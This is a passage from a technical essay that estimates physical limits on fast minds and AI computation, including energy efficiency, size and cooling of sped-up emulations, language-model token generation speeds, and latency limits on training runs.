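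Today's figure of 10¹³ is close to the peak manufacturers advertise. Starting from Sharma's sustained figure instead leaves a gap of 7.5 orders of magnitude, part of which would be closed by using existing chips better.

The assumption of 10 erasures per FLOP is optimistic for ordinary circuits. A simple 8-bit multiplier uses 64 AND gates to combine the digits in pairs, and at about 1.19 bits per gate, these discard about 76 bits before the multiplier adds the results. To get close to 10 erasures, a chip would have to do most of each multiplication reversibly. Conventional chips also use at least 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit for each reliable switch, so they would stop well short of Forethought's ceiling.

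Sandberg's 2015 essay projected that computers would reach the Landauer limit in about 2048 if Koomey's law continued. That date looks too early on the essay's own figures. An average of 1.1 nanojoules per operation is 4 × 10¹¹ times the limit, so efficiency would have to double 39 times, which would take until about 2075. If efficiency doubled every two years, computers would reach the limit in the 2090s.

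A 200-fold gain would bring some artificial minds below the brain's 20 watts. A mind running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw 5 watts if the gain applied to Sharma's sustained figure, or half a watt if it applied to Forethought's. At the ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, it would draw only 33 microwatts. One of the most detailed emulations, needing 10²⁵ FLOP/s, would still draw about 330 kilowatts at that ceiling, over 16,000 times as much as the brain, unless its computer were reversible.

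## A human-like mind running a million times faster

A machine that thinks at human speed can be as wide as a continent and still match the brain's signal delays, if its signals travel at close to the speed of light. A machine that thinks a million times faster can be only about a millionth as wide, because each signal has a millionth of the time to arrive. If each operation takes the same energy, the faster machine also draws a million times as much power, so much more heat has to escape from a much smaller volume.

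### The size rule

Suppose that a signal must cross the fast mind in the same subjective time as it takes to cross a human brain. If the brain's crossing delay is t and the speed-up is S, the real time available is t/S. A signal travelling at speed v covers a distance of vt/S in that time, so

greatest width = v × t ÷ S.

The table uses an assumed crossing delay of 10 milliseconds, between the 25 milliseconds of a thin myelinated fibre and the 1.5 milliseconds of the fastest fibres in the body. The power in the last column is 20 watts multiplied by the speed-up, assuming the mind uses as much energy per operation as the brain.

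| Speed-up | Subjective time in one real second | Time to cross | Width at light speed | Width at fibre speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 10 microseconds | 3 km | 2 km | 20 kW |
| 1 million | 12 days | 10 nanoseconds | 3 m | 2 m | 20 MW |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 10 picoseconds | 3 mm | 2 mm | 20 GW |

The maximum size of a fast mind depends as much on the assumed signal delay as on the speed-up. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* puts the brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds and attributes it to the brain's size and the speed of its fibres. A mind running a million times faster could be 30 metres wide if it only had to shorten that response time in proportion, but only 30 centimetres wide if each signal had to cross it in the equivalent of the millisecond that a synapse takes.

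The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation for minds at human speed in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He required a signal to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. With nerve signals at 120 metres per second, a brain could then be at most 0.11 cubic metres, or a sphere 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could be 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, or a sphere 1,050 kilometres across, about the size of a dwarf planet. An electronic mind running a million times faster could therefore be at most 1.05 metres across. This is about a third of the 3 metres in the table, because Bostrom counts the return journey and his volume implies signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light.

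Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, applies the same limit to any computer whose parts exchange signals in every cycle. (He prints the greatest distance between them as t/c, where t is the length of a cycle and c the speed of light, but it should be c × t.)

### The heat from 20 megawatts

Twenty megawatts is about a hundredth of the Hoover Dam's capacity. A sphere of 1.2 litres, roughly the volume of a brain, is 13 centimetres across and has a surface of 540 square centimetres. If it produced 20 megawatts, the heat flux would be

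20,000,000 W ÷ 540 cm² ≈ 37,000 W/cm².

The Sun's surface gives off about 6,300 watts per square centimetre, a sixth as much as the sphere. To lose this heat by radiation alone, the sphere would need a surface temperature of about 9,000 kelvin, too hot for any solid to survive. The slightly larger brain outline used earlier, 600 square centimetres, would give 33,000 watts per square centimetre.

A million-fold mind can be larger than a brain, however. An H100 chip releases up to 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon, so 100 watts per square centimetre is a realistic figure for chips with good cooling. At that flux, the mind would need

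20,000,000 W ÷ 100 W/cm² = 200,000 cm² = 20 m²

of chip area. If boards and cooling channels together took up one centimetre of thickness, the whole stack would fill 0.2 cubic metres, a cube less than 60 centimetres wide. Cooling it would take about 480 litres of water a second, warming by 10 degrees. Light would cross the cube from corner to corner in 3.4 nanoseconds, and a signal at fibre speed would take 5. Hardware as efficient as the brain could therefore run a million times faster within both the delay limit and the cooling limit.

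### Where the design fails

Present chips use much more energy than the brain for the same estimated amount of computing. The next table multiplies power estimates for a mind at human speed by a million, keeping the cooling and the spacing between boards the same. The stack must be smaller than 14 cubic metres to fit in a sphere 3 metres across.

| Assumption | Power at human speed | Power at a million times | Chip area | Volume of stack | Water per second |
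|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's energy per operation | 20 W | 20 MW | 20 m² | 0.2 m³ | 0.5 m³ |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 2026 chips | 1 kW | 1 GW | 1,000 m² | 10 m³ | 24 m³ |
| The same, reading every synapse once a subjective second | 90 kW | 90 GW | 90,000 m² | 900 m³ | 2,100 m³ |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s on 2026 chips | 1 GW | 10¹⁵ W | 10⁹ m² | 10⁷ m³ | 24 million m³ |

The gigawatt machine would barely fit. Even if cooling channels took up half its cross-section, water would have to flow through them at about 7 metres per second. Once the hardware also has to read the synapses, the design fails, because the chips would fill 64 times the available space and cooling them would take roughly the flow of the Rhine. The 200-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues think possible for conventional chips would shrink this larger machine to 450 megawatts and 4.5 cubic metres, which fits. The most demanding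 emulation in the table would need far better hardware. At Forethought's ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, it would draw 33 megawatts and could also fit. The obstacle to a million-fold speedup is therefore the efficiency of present hardware, although a design near Forethought's ceiling may never be practical.

These figures also assume that doubling the speed only doubles the power. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of brain emulations, or ems, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) similarly expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, up to at least about a million times human speed. Neurons are slow and work in parallel, so at human speed one fast circuit can simulate many of them in turn. To run the mind faster, engineers can add circuits and give each one fewer neurons. Once every neuron has its own circuits, only faster switching can help, and chips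 usually need a higher voltage to switch faster, so each switch takes more energy.

Switching time becomes a problem at about the same speed. At a million-fold speed-up, the millisecond a signal takes to cross a synapse shrinks to a nanosecond. That is less than two clock cycles of an H100, or enough time for ten transistor switches in sequence at 100 picoseconds each. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a digital brain a speed-up of 10,000 even if every spike needs 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. At 100 picoseconds each, those operations take 100 nanoseconds, which is 10,000 times shorter than a millisecond. To reach a million, the designers would have to cut the sequence to ten switches or use transistors 100 times faster. Sandberg notes that some semiconductor and optical devices already switch in picoseconds.

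Switching along the way also reduces the permitted width. If the switches on a signal's path take a total time s, the rule becomes

greatest width = v × (t/S − s).

Fifty switches at 100 picoseconds would use up 5 of the 10 nanoseconds and leave room for only 1.5 metres.

With present technology, signal delay and heat would each rule out a mind running a billion times faster than a human one. A signal would have 10 picoseconds to cross it, a tenth of the time one transistor takes to switch. At the brain's energy per operation, the mind would produce 20 gigawatts of heat in a ball 3 millimetres wide. If the ball were silicon, it would vaporise in about 30 nanoseconds, or half a minute of the mind's own time. Even at Forethought's ceiling on energy efficiency, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at human speed would draw 33 kilowatts, over a thousand times what the ball's surface could release at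 100 watts per square centimetre.

Under the same assumptions, heat and signal delay allow a speed-up of nearly 100 million times. Such a mind would be about 3 centimetres wide and draw 3.3 kilowatts. This limit depends heavily on the assumed number of operations and the cooling, and it would not apply to a reversible computer.

### Bodies and senses for a fast mind

In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted by Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom imagines an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a person. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A million-fold mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (An eight-hour day would contain about 900 subjective years.)

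The physical world would seem almost frozen. Bostrom writes that a mind at 10,000 times human speed could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A cup takes 0.39 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimetres high, so just over an hour is more accurate. At a million times human speed, the fall would seem to take four and a half days.

Bostrom suggests that a fast mind would prefer virtual reality, or would act on the world through tiny tools. Small limbs can move back and forth faster than large ones because a limb's natural period shrinks in proportion to its length. Hanson uses this relationship to argue that an em (a brain emulation) running at 1,000 times human speed would find it natural to control a body a thousandth of human height, about 1.7 millimetres tall. Gravity would seem weaker and wind stronger. A dropped object would take 19 subjective seconds to fall the height of that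 body, compared with about 0.6 seconds for a full-sized person.

If the em's computer used as much energy per operation as the brain does, it would draw 20 kilowatts and could not fit inside such a body, so it would have to control the body from nearby. The matching body for a mind running a million times faster than a human's would be 1.7 micrometres tall, about the size of a bacterium.

Noise would also limit fast senses. Sandberg points out that sampling the world more often leaves less light or sound in each sample, until random noise drowns out the signal. At a million-fold speedup, an eye that collected light for the usual subjective time would receive a millionth of the usual amount, so full sunlight would give it about as much light per glance as a person gets on a moonlit night. Sandberg concludes that fast computation suits small systems that act in intense surroundings.

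### The distance between fast minds

A signal travelling at light speed takes 0.13 seconds to cover the 40,000 kilometres around the Earth, which a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience as 37 hours. Bostrom compares this delay to air travel. Light is about a million times faster than a jet, so if such a mind sent itself around the world as data, the journey would feel about as long as a jet flight does to a human passenger. Phoning someone far away would take as long as visiting them, because the call and the mind would both travel at light speed.

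The table gives the subjective wait for a reply, with signals at light speed and an instant answer.

| Distance to the other mind | Wait at 1,000 times | Wait at a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.0001 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 300 m | 0.002 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 15 km | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 20,000 km, the far side of the Earth | 2.2 minutes | 37 hours |

Hanson says that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. At 1,000 times human speed, that means living within 15 kilometres of each other, a figure that matches a human reaction time of a tenth of a second. At a million times human speed, they would have to be within 15 metres.

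Keith Henson, an engineer who helped found a space settlement movement in the 1970s, based a forecast on this problem in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He argues that people who upload their minds would compete to think faster until they reached the limits of their hardware. He puts the brain's equivalent clock rate at 200 cycles a second, so even a modest 200-megahertz computer would allow a millionfold speed-up. He accepts a wait of two subjective seconds in conversation, which would require everyone to be within 300 metres of each other.

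Henson therefore imagines a hollow sphere 300 metres across in the deep ocean, covered with a single layer of minds. Each mind runs on a 10-centimetre cube, so the sphere's surface of 283,000 square metres holds about 28 million of them. At the 20 kilowatts he allows for each, they would use about 560 gigawatts in total (his figure is 540). A litre of seawater flowing through each cube every second would warm by about 5 degrees. Together the cubes would need 28,000 cubic metres of water a second, more than a tenth of the flow of the Amazon.

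Twenty kilowatts is a thousandth of what a mind running a million times faster than a human's would need at the brain's efficiency. Henson simply assumes that the hardware is a thousand times more efficient. Without that improvement, the heat flux through each cube would be 200,000 watts per square centimetre, and the community would draw about 28 times humanity's current power use. His plan is within the physical limit if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a mind, since hardware at Forethought's ceiling could run such a mind a million times faster on 33 watts.

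Each tenfold increase in speed would shrink the community's width tenfold and its surface a hundredfold. By Henson's count, 2.8 billion minds could live together at 100,000 times human speed, but only 2,800 at 100 million times, which he suggests may be the maximum speed. He calls the result "a physics-enforced oligarchy". He would leave about a tenth of the computers empty so that anyone who wanted a faster conversation could move closer to the other person.

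Some of his delays are wrong. He gives three days for a reply from the other side of the Earth and two months for one from the Moon, both about twice the correct values. His 2,169 years for the far side of the Earth's orbit should be about 63. Even the correct delays are too long for ordinary conversation at a million-fold speedup.

High-frequency trading is a real example of signal delay giving firms a reason to shorten distances. Henson quotes a talk describing trading firms that hollowed out buildings in Lower Manhattan to be close to the point where internet cables enter New York. This put them eight microseconds ahead of traders on Wall Street, a time in which light travels only 1.6 kilometres through fibre. The example shows that short delays are valuable in a race to trade first, which is a much narrower case than a whole society.

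Hanson expects a less extreme outcome. Most of his ems run at about 1,000 times human speed, because they can then meet people across a whole city without moving their computers. Managers and programmers run faster than most. He thinks speeds would cluster at a few standard levels, each about eight times the last, so that ems could easily talk to others at the same level. His ems choose speeds to suit their work rather than to compete for status, as Henson's do. A large community also has an economic advantage over a small, fast one if it offers more people to work and trade with.

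### Cooling a city of fast minds

*The Age of Em* describes dense cities in which cooling pipes take up about half the volume. The pipes branch like blood vessels to bring cold fluid close to every computer. They might carry in a slurry of ice and water and carry out water near boiling point. If half the slurry were ice, each kilogram would absorb about 590 kilojoules, 14 times as much as water that warms by 10 degrees. The computers would have to tolerate temperatures close to 100 °C, where the Landauer limit is about a quarter higher than at room temperature.

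In his blog post *A Future Of Pipes*, Hanson argues that such pipes would let cities grow very large. He cites a design in which the share of a city's volume taken up by pipes rises by a fixed amount each time the volume doubles. He concludes that "cooling does not seem to limit feasible city size", at least near a large supply of cold air or water.

This cannot continue forever, because the pipes cannot take up more than the city's whole volume and the fluid still has to cross its outer surface. But the limit may be far off. A cube one kilometre wide that produced 100 watts per litre would release 10¹⁴ watts. Cooling it would take about 170,000 cubic metres of the half-frozen slurry per second, nearly the flow of the Amazon. If pipes opened over half of one side of the cube, the slurry would enter at only about 0.3 metres per second. Getting the slurry in would therefore be easier than finding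 enough ice or somewhere to release the heat, which is five times what humanity now produces.

### Whether a fast mind has to be small

The size rule assumes that distant parts of a mind need to exchange signals as often as distant parts of a brain do. If the parts can work alone for longer, the machine can be wider. At a million-fold speedup, parts that exchange results once every subjective second can be 300 metres apart. The distance grows to 18 kilometres if they exchange results once a subjective minute, and to 26,000 kilometres if they do so once a subjective day, which is enough for the parts to be anywhere on Earth.

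Organisations work this way. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can react immediately because the company has already decided who should be there and what they should do. The company as a whole may have taken months to work out those rules, and it does no new thinking during the theft.

The same notes explain why a group of minds cannot always replace a fast one. A person who ran ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would finish only a little sooner than one. Groups do best when a task divides into parts that need little communication. Distant hardware doesn't speed up a long series of steps that must be done in order, and any wait for its results slows the work down.

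A spread-out mind could also place copies of itself near the events it needs to respond to, so that they could act without waiting for a signal from the centre. *Scenarios and branch points* considers copies sent out in advance. The mind communicates with them based on predictions of how the situation will change, and they reach joint decisions without staying synchronised. But the copies may make conflicting decisions, and established results in computer science limit how well they can avoid this. When the link between two copies fails, each has to either act on information that may be out of date or wait until contact returns. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group of copies will reach agreement when even one of them may fail. Waiting usually solves both problems in practice, but it delays the responses that the copies were meant to speed up.

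Some critics argue that a fast mind might not object to waiting. One commenter on *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, an essay about the subjective distances that fast minds would face, wrote that most possible minds "just don't care". A reader of Henson's essay suggested that a mind 1,000 times faster could manage 1,000 times as many projects while it waited for answers. Both replies weaken Henson's claim that fast societies must stay small, which depends partly on human impatience. But a single chain of thought would still take just as long if each of its steps had to cross the machine.

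The size rule is therefore strictest for an emulation, which has to reproduce the timing and connections of a particular brain. Hanson assumes that engineers understand emulations too poorly to make more than small changes to their organisation, so they could not redesign one to send fewer long-distance signals. An AI designed from the start for long delays could be much wider than 3 metres if its urgent thinking took place within small regions that rarely had to wait for one another.

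## A language model generating text as fast as possible

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the steps in a single stream of text must run one after another. Many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a hard question, so the time per token determines how fast a model can work through a problem.

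### One token, step by step

A large model has dozens of layers, sometimes more than a hundred, and each layer contains large tables of numbers called weights. To produce a token, the computer multiplies its data by the first layer's weights, passes the result to the second layer, and so on. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

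Reading the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip reads its memory at 3.3 terabytes a second, so it would need 42 milliseconds to read all the weights if its 80-gigabyte memory could hold them. The arithmetic is about two operations per weight, which would take 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, about 1/300 of the reading time.

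Companies use the idle arithmetic capacity by serving many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone's next token. With about 300 users, calculating takes as long as reading the weights. *SiFAR* (2026) describes this as giving up speed for each user to produce more text in total. The computer also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model, that record takes up nearly 16 gigabytes per user after 64,000 tokens, according to *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia researchers of how fast such models could run.

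To read the weights faster, engineers divide each layer among several chips. Each chip then computes only part of the result, so the chips have to exchange and add their partial results before the calculation can continue. The number of exchanges per layer depends on the design. Davies and colleagues assume three. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes four for a standard model on many chips, but notes that running the two halves of each layer in parallel can reduce this to two.

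### How much of the delay is due to light

Suppose a model has 100 layers, with two exchanges per layer and 2 microseconds per exchange. The exchanges for one token take

100 × 2 × 2 microseconds = 400 microseconds, or 0.4 milliseconds.

The machine can then produce at most 2,500 tokens a second, even if reading and arithmetic take no time. If the chips are 2 metres apart, light in a fibre crosses the gap in 10 nanoseconds, which is half a per cent of the 2 microseconds each exchange takes. If that were the only delay, the machine could produce 500,000 tokens a second. Light could cross 400 metres of fibre in 2 microseconds, so the size rule for fast minds would allow a machine much larger than a rack of chips.

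Switching and coordination take up most of the time in an exchange between chips. Nvidia explains that before any data moves, the system has to choose a link, synchronise the chips at both ends and settle conflicts between chips that need the same link. For the small amounts of data in a single user's token, these steps can take longer than the transfer.

Standard software adds more delay. Using figures from Nvidia's own code, Erdil estimates that it takes 6.8 microseconds to start an exchange on H100s, plus about 4 microseconds to start each calculation. A model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer would spend 3.5 milliseconds per token on these starting delays alone, which limits it to about 290 tokens a second.

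Better engineering can remove much of this delay. Davies and colleagues mention Anton, a specialised computer whose chips can pass data to a neighbouring chip in 50 nanoseconds. Light would take a fifth of that time to cross 2 metres of fibre.

### Why adding chips stops helping

Erdil, who also worked on the chip-efficiency estimate by Ho and colleagues, combined the two delays in a simple formula:

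time per token = L × r × 2h × (√N − 1) + W ÷ (N × B).

The first term is the time the chips spend exchanging data. L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, h the time for data to pass from one chip to the next, and N the number of chips. The square root appears because engineers can divide each table of weights into a grid, so each exchange involves only one row or column of chips. The second term is the time the chips spend reading the weights, where W is the size of the weights and B the memory speed of one chip.

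With more chips, reading from memory takes less time, but exchanges between chips take longer. The table gives the formula's results for Llama 3 70B on H100s, assuming four exchanges per layer and 1 microsecond per hop.

| Chips | Reading | Exchanges | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignoring storage) | 42 ms | 0 | 42 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
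| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 160 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms | 50 |

The fastest arrangement uses about 26 chips, and adding more makes the model slower. The slowdown in the last row is larger than it would be in practice, because engineers would connect so many chips in a branching pattern with shorter routes.

For large models, the shortest possible time per token is roughly proportional to

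(L × r × h)^(2/3) × (W ÷ B)^(1/3).

Halving the exchange delay therefore cuts the time per token by 37 per cent, while doubling the memory speed cuts it by only 21 per cent. Erdil assumes that the number of layers in a model grows with the fourth root of the number of weights. Under the formula, the time per token then grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed.

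Published speeds fit this rule well. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at their fastest. Starting from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil warns against reading too much into the match, since the formula omits several effects that seem to cancel out. The rule also covers only models that use all their weights for every token, while many recent models are divided into "experts" and use only a few of them at a time.

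Cost usually keeps services below their maximum speed. Twenty-six H100s draw up to 18 kilowatts, so generating text for a single user at 235 tokens a second would take up to 77 joules per token. If the same chips served 300 users at that speed, each token would take about a quarter of a joule, but this estimate is too optimistic because the chips would have to exchange 300 times as much data. Sharing still saves energy. In one case that Davies and colleagues modelled, lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second allowed nearly 30 times as much text per watt.

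### Measured speeds in 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 45 tokens a second in its strongest setting. The firm has also listed it at 54, and its Korean edition at 71, so the readings vary considerably. The next table compares these speeds with others the firm measured. The last column divides each speed by 3.3 tokens a second, roughly the rate of a person talking at 150 words a minute.

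| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's service | 45 to 71 | 14 to 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | about 60 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 181 | 54 |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest GPU service | about 146 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras wafers | 981 | 290 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 1,000 |

A token of text is not a fixed amount of thought, so these multiples are not speed-ups in the sense used for minds. A slower model can also finish first if it needs fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a wait of 214 seconds before the first token of the answer appears. If the model spends all of that time writing out its reasoning at 45 to 71 tokens a second, it writes 10,000 to 15,000 tokens. At 3,431 tokens a second, the same text would take three to four and a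 half seconds.

The two rows for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, give the clearest comparison of hardware because the model is the same. Cerebras (2026) reports that it ran 6.7 times faster on the company's machines than on the next-fastest service using GPUs (graphics processors). GPUs can do somewhat better with other models. vLLM, an open-source software project for running models, reports 163 tokens a second for a single user of Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion weights, with each layer divided eight ways.

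Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips. Cerebras makes one giant chip, including its memory, from most of a wafer, so data can move between its parts without leaving the silicon. Kimi K2.6 is too large for a single wafer, so Cerebras divides the weights among several and passes intermediate results between them. Even on a wafer, most of the delay comes from sources other than light's travel time. Light would cross the wafer's 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, while Davies and colleagues allow 800 nanoseconds for an exchange across a hypothetical chip of this kind.

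The Groq 3 LPX instead uses many small chips, 256 to a rack, each with 500 megabytes of on-chip memory that it can read at 150 terabytes a second, 45 times the speed of an H100's memory. If all 256 worked on every layer together, they could read the 62 gigabytes of Gemma 4 31B, at two bytes per weight, in less than 2 microseconds. Even if only eight worked at a time, reading would take about 50 microseconds. At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes about 290 microseconds, so reading the weights can take up only a small part of that time.

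Most of the remaining time is probably spent on arithmetic and exchanges between chips. The Groq software shortens the exchanges by planning every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so links don't have to be assigned while the model runs. Each chip also sends its results in small pieces as soon as they are ready, while it calculates the rest. The system ran at almost the same speed with 10,000 tokens of earlier text as with 100,000, which suggests reading the conversation record was not the main limit either.

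The manufacturers set up the systems that produced both of the fastest results, and Cerebras gave Artificial Analysis private access, so a public service with many users might be slower. Gemma is also a small model. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, Davies and colleagues calculate a maximum of about 750 tokens a second on 128 chips with the kind of memory used in recent GPUs. They estimate that large models could reach between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens a second with faster memory, but only if each exchange between chips takes about a microsecond.

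On-chip memory takes up far more silicon per bit than ordinary memory, so a model stored in it needs many more chips. Davies and colleagues find that such designs produce nearly ten times less text per watt when speed is not a priority.

### Stacking memory on the processor

Ordinary AI chips have stacks of memory beside the processor. Putting the memory on top would shorten the wires and leave room for many more of them. But the processor produces most of the heat, and much of it would leave through the memory, which tolerates high temperatures less well. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) notes that heat from a neighbouring processor can affect the memory's temperature more than the memory's own heat does.

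Imec (2025), a Belgian chip research institute, simulated a GPU with memory stacks on top and found that it would reach 140.7 °C while training an AI model. Design changes and better cooling together lowered this to 70.8 °C. One measure, halving the GPU's clock rate, slowed the training by 28 per cent, according to TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*.

A later imec design turns the memory chips on edge, with strips of silicon, copper or diamond between them to conduct heat upwards. In simulations reported in *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026), this lowered the peak temperature from 121.7 to 103.4 °C with the same amount of memory. Taller stacks were hotter because the heat had further to travel. Tighter packing also raised the temperature. In a stack 5 millimetres high with copper strips, doubling the memory from 337 to 674 gigabytes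 raised the peak from 100.2 to 118.7 °C. Replacing the copper with diamond in the 337-gigabyte stack lowered the peak to 86.9 °C.

The smallest of these stacks could supply 58.8 terabytes a second, 18 times the bandwidth of an H100's memory. In Erdil's formula, that would raise the maximum speed of Llama 3 70B from 235 to about 810 tokens a second, on four chips instead of 26. Two thirds of the time saved would come from shorter exchanges between fewer chips. However, each extra layer of memory makes the heat harder to remove.

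### Drafting several tokens at once

A small model can draft the next few tokens for a large model to check. The large model can check the whole draft in one pass because it can process tokens in parallel once it has them. This takes only slightly longer than generating one token, since the chip reads the weights once either way and has spare arithmetic capacity.

The system compares the probabilities that the two models gave each drafted token. It accepts the token if the large model's probability is at least as high as the small model's. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token from an adjusted version of the large model's probabilities. The resulting text has the same statistics as if the large model had written it alone,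 so drafting changes the speed of generation without affecting quality.

If the system accepts each token with probability a, a draft of g tokens yields on average

(1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens per pass of the large model. Erdil found acceptance rates between 70 and 90 per cent for models in the Llama series. At 80 per cent, a five-token draft yields 3.4 tokens per pass, and even an endless draft would yield only 5.

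The small model still has to write its draft one token at a time. By Erdil's simple formula, Llama 3 70B takes about 4.3 milliseconds per pass and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 takes 1.0. A five-token draft plus one check takes 9.4 milliseconds and yields 3.4 tokens on average, which at 2.8 milliseconds per token is about 50 per cent faster than the large model alone. The gain grows with the difference in size between the two models, and in Erdil's full model drafting roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost. Cerebras also used drafting to reach 981 tokens a second.

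Generation remains serial with drafting, because each check must pass through all the layers in order and the next draft cannot be completed until the check determines which tokens to accept. In the 100-layer example, a pass takes at least 0.4 milliseconds, so five-token drafts would raise the ceiling from 2,500 to about 8,400 tokens a second if drafting took no time. The gain is largest for predictable text, such as routine computer code, and smallest for a surprising step in an argument, which the small model is unlikely to predict. Davies and colleagues conclude that to reach 10,000 tokens a second, large models will need changes beyond faster hardware, such as fewer weights, shorter contexts or new methods that produce more tokens in parallel.

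## An AI training cluster: how delay and power limit the largest runs

A language model generates text one token at a time, but it can train on millions of tokens at once because the training text already exists. Developers therefore use far more chips to train a model than to generate text for one user. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. More chips would have shortened the run, but only to a limited extent, because some steps must happen one after another.

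### Two chains of serial steps

A model trains on text in batches of several million tokens. It predicts each token in the batch from the text before it, and the software compares the predictions with the real text. The software then calculates, for every weight, which small change would have improved the predictions. It averages these changes over the batch, applies them and moves on to the next batch.

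Training has two chains of steps that must run in order. Within a batch, data passes forwards through the layers to make predictions, then backwards to calculate corrections. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) counts two large multiplications per layer in each direction, so a model with 100 layers needs 400 in a row. The batches form the second chain, because each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

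Chips can share the rest of the work, although this doesn't shorten either chain. Engineers can give each group of chips its own part of the batch (data parallelism) or divide each layer's weights among several chips (tensor parallelism). They can also give successive layers to different chips, which work like stations on an assembly line (pipeline parallelism). Training for Falcon-180B, a model from 2023, combined all three methods. It split the batch 64 ways, the layers into 8 groups and each layer's weights 8 ways, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

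### The critical batch size

Larger batches would reduce the number of batches in the chain. A larger batch gives a more accurate average correction, so the model can take a bigger step each time. At first, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the average is accurate enough that extra tokens add little. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) defines this as the size beyond which the number of steps needed to reach a given level of error falls much more slowly than the batch grows.

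McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use:

progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + c/b),

where b is the batch size and c the critical batch size. A batch of exactly the critical size makes half the greatest possible progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91 per cent of it, so ten times the computing buys only 1.8 times the progress.

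### The latency wall

A chip needs a minimum time for each multiplication, however small its share of the work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Exchanging results with other chips also takes microseconds, so they allow 9 microseconds for each step in the chain. They assume 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a run of three months, or 7.8 million seconds. They also assume 20 tokens of text per weight, a rule from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, which looked for the best model a given amount of computing can produce. The longest feasible run then follows in five steps:

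1. A batch takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion batches.
3. At 4 million tokens each, these contain about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per weight, the model can have about 430 trillion weights.
5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the whole run takes about 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A larger run could not finish in three months on this hardware, however many chips it used. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the latency wall. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts it at a similar level, 400 trillion weights and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, for a model with 120 layers.

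The same reasoning gives a minimum time for smaller runs. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 16 trillion tokens, or 4 million batches of 4 million tokens. Each batch would have taken 1.5 seconds on average in the actual run. At 3.6 milliseconds per batch, the run would take about four hours, and adding more H100s could not shorten it.

In general, the largest run is

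0.3 × (B × T ÷ (4 × L × t))² FLOP,

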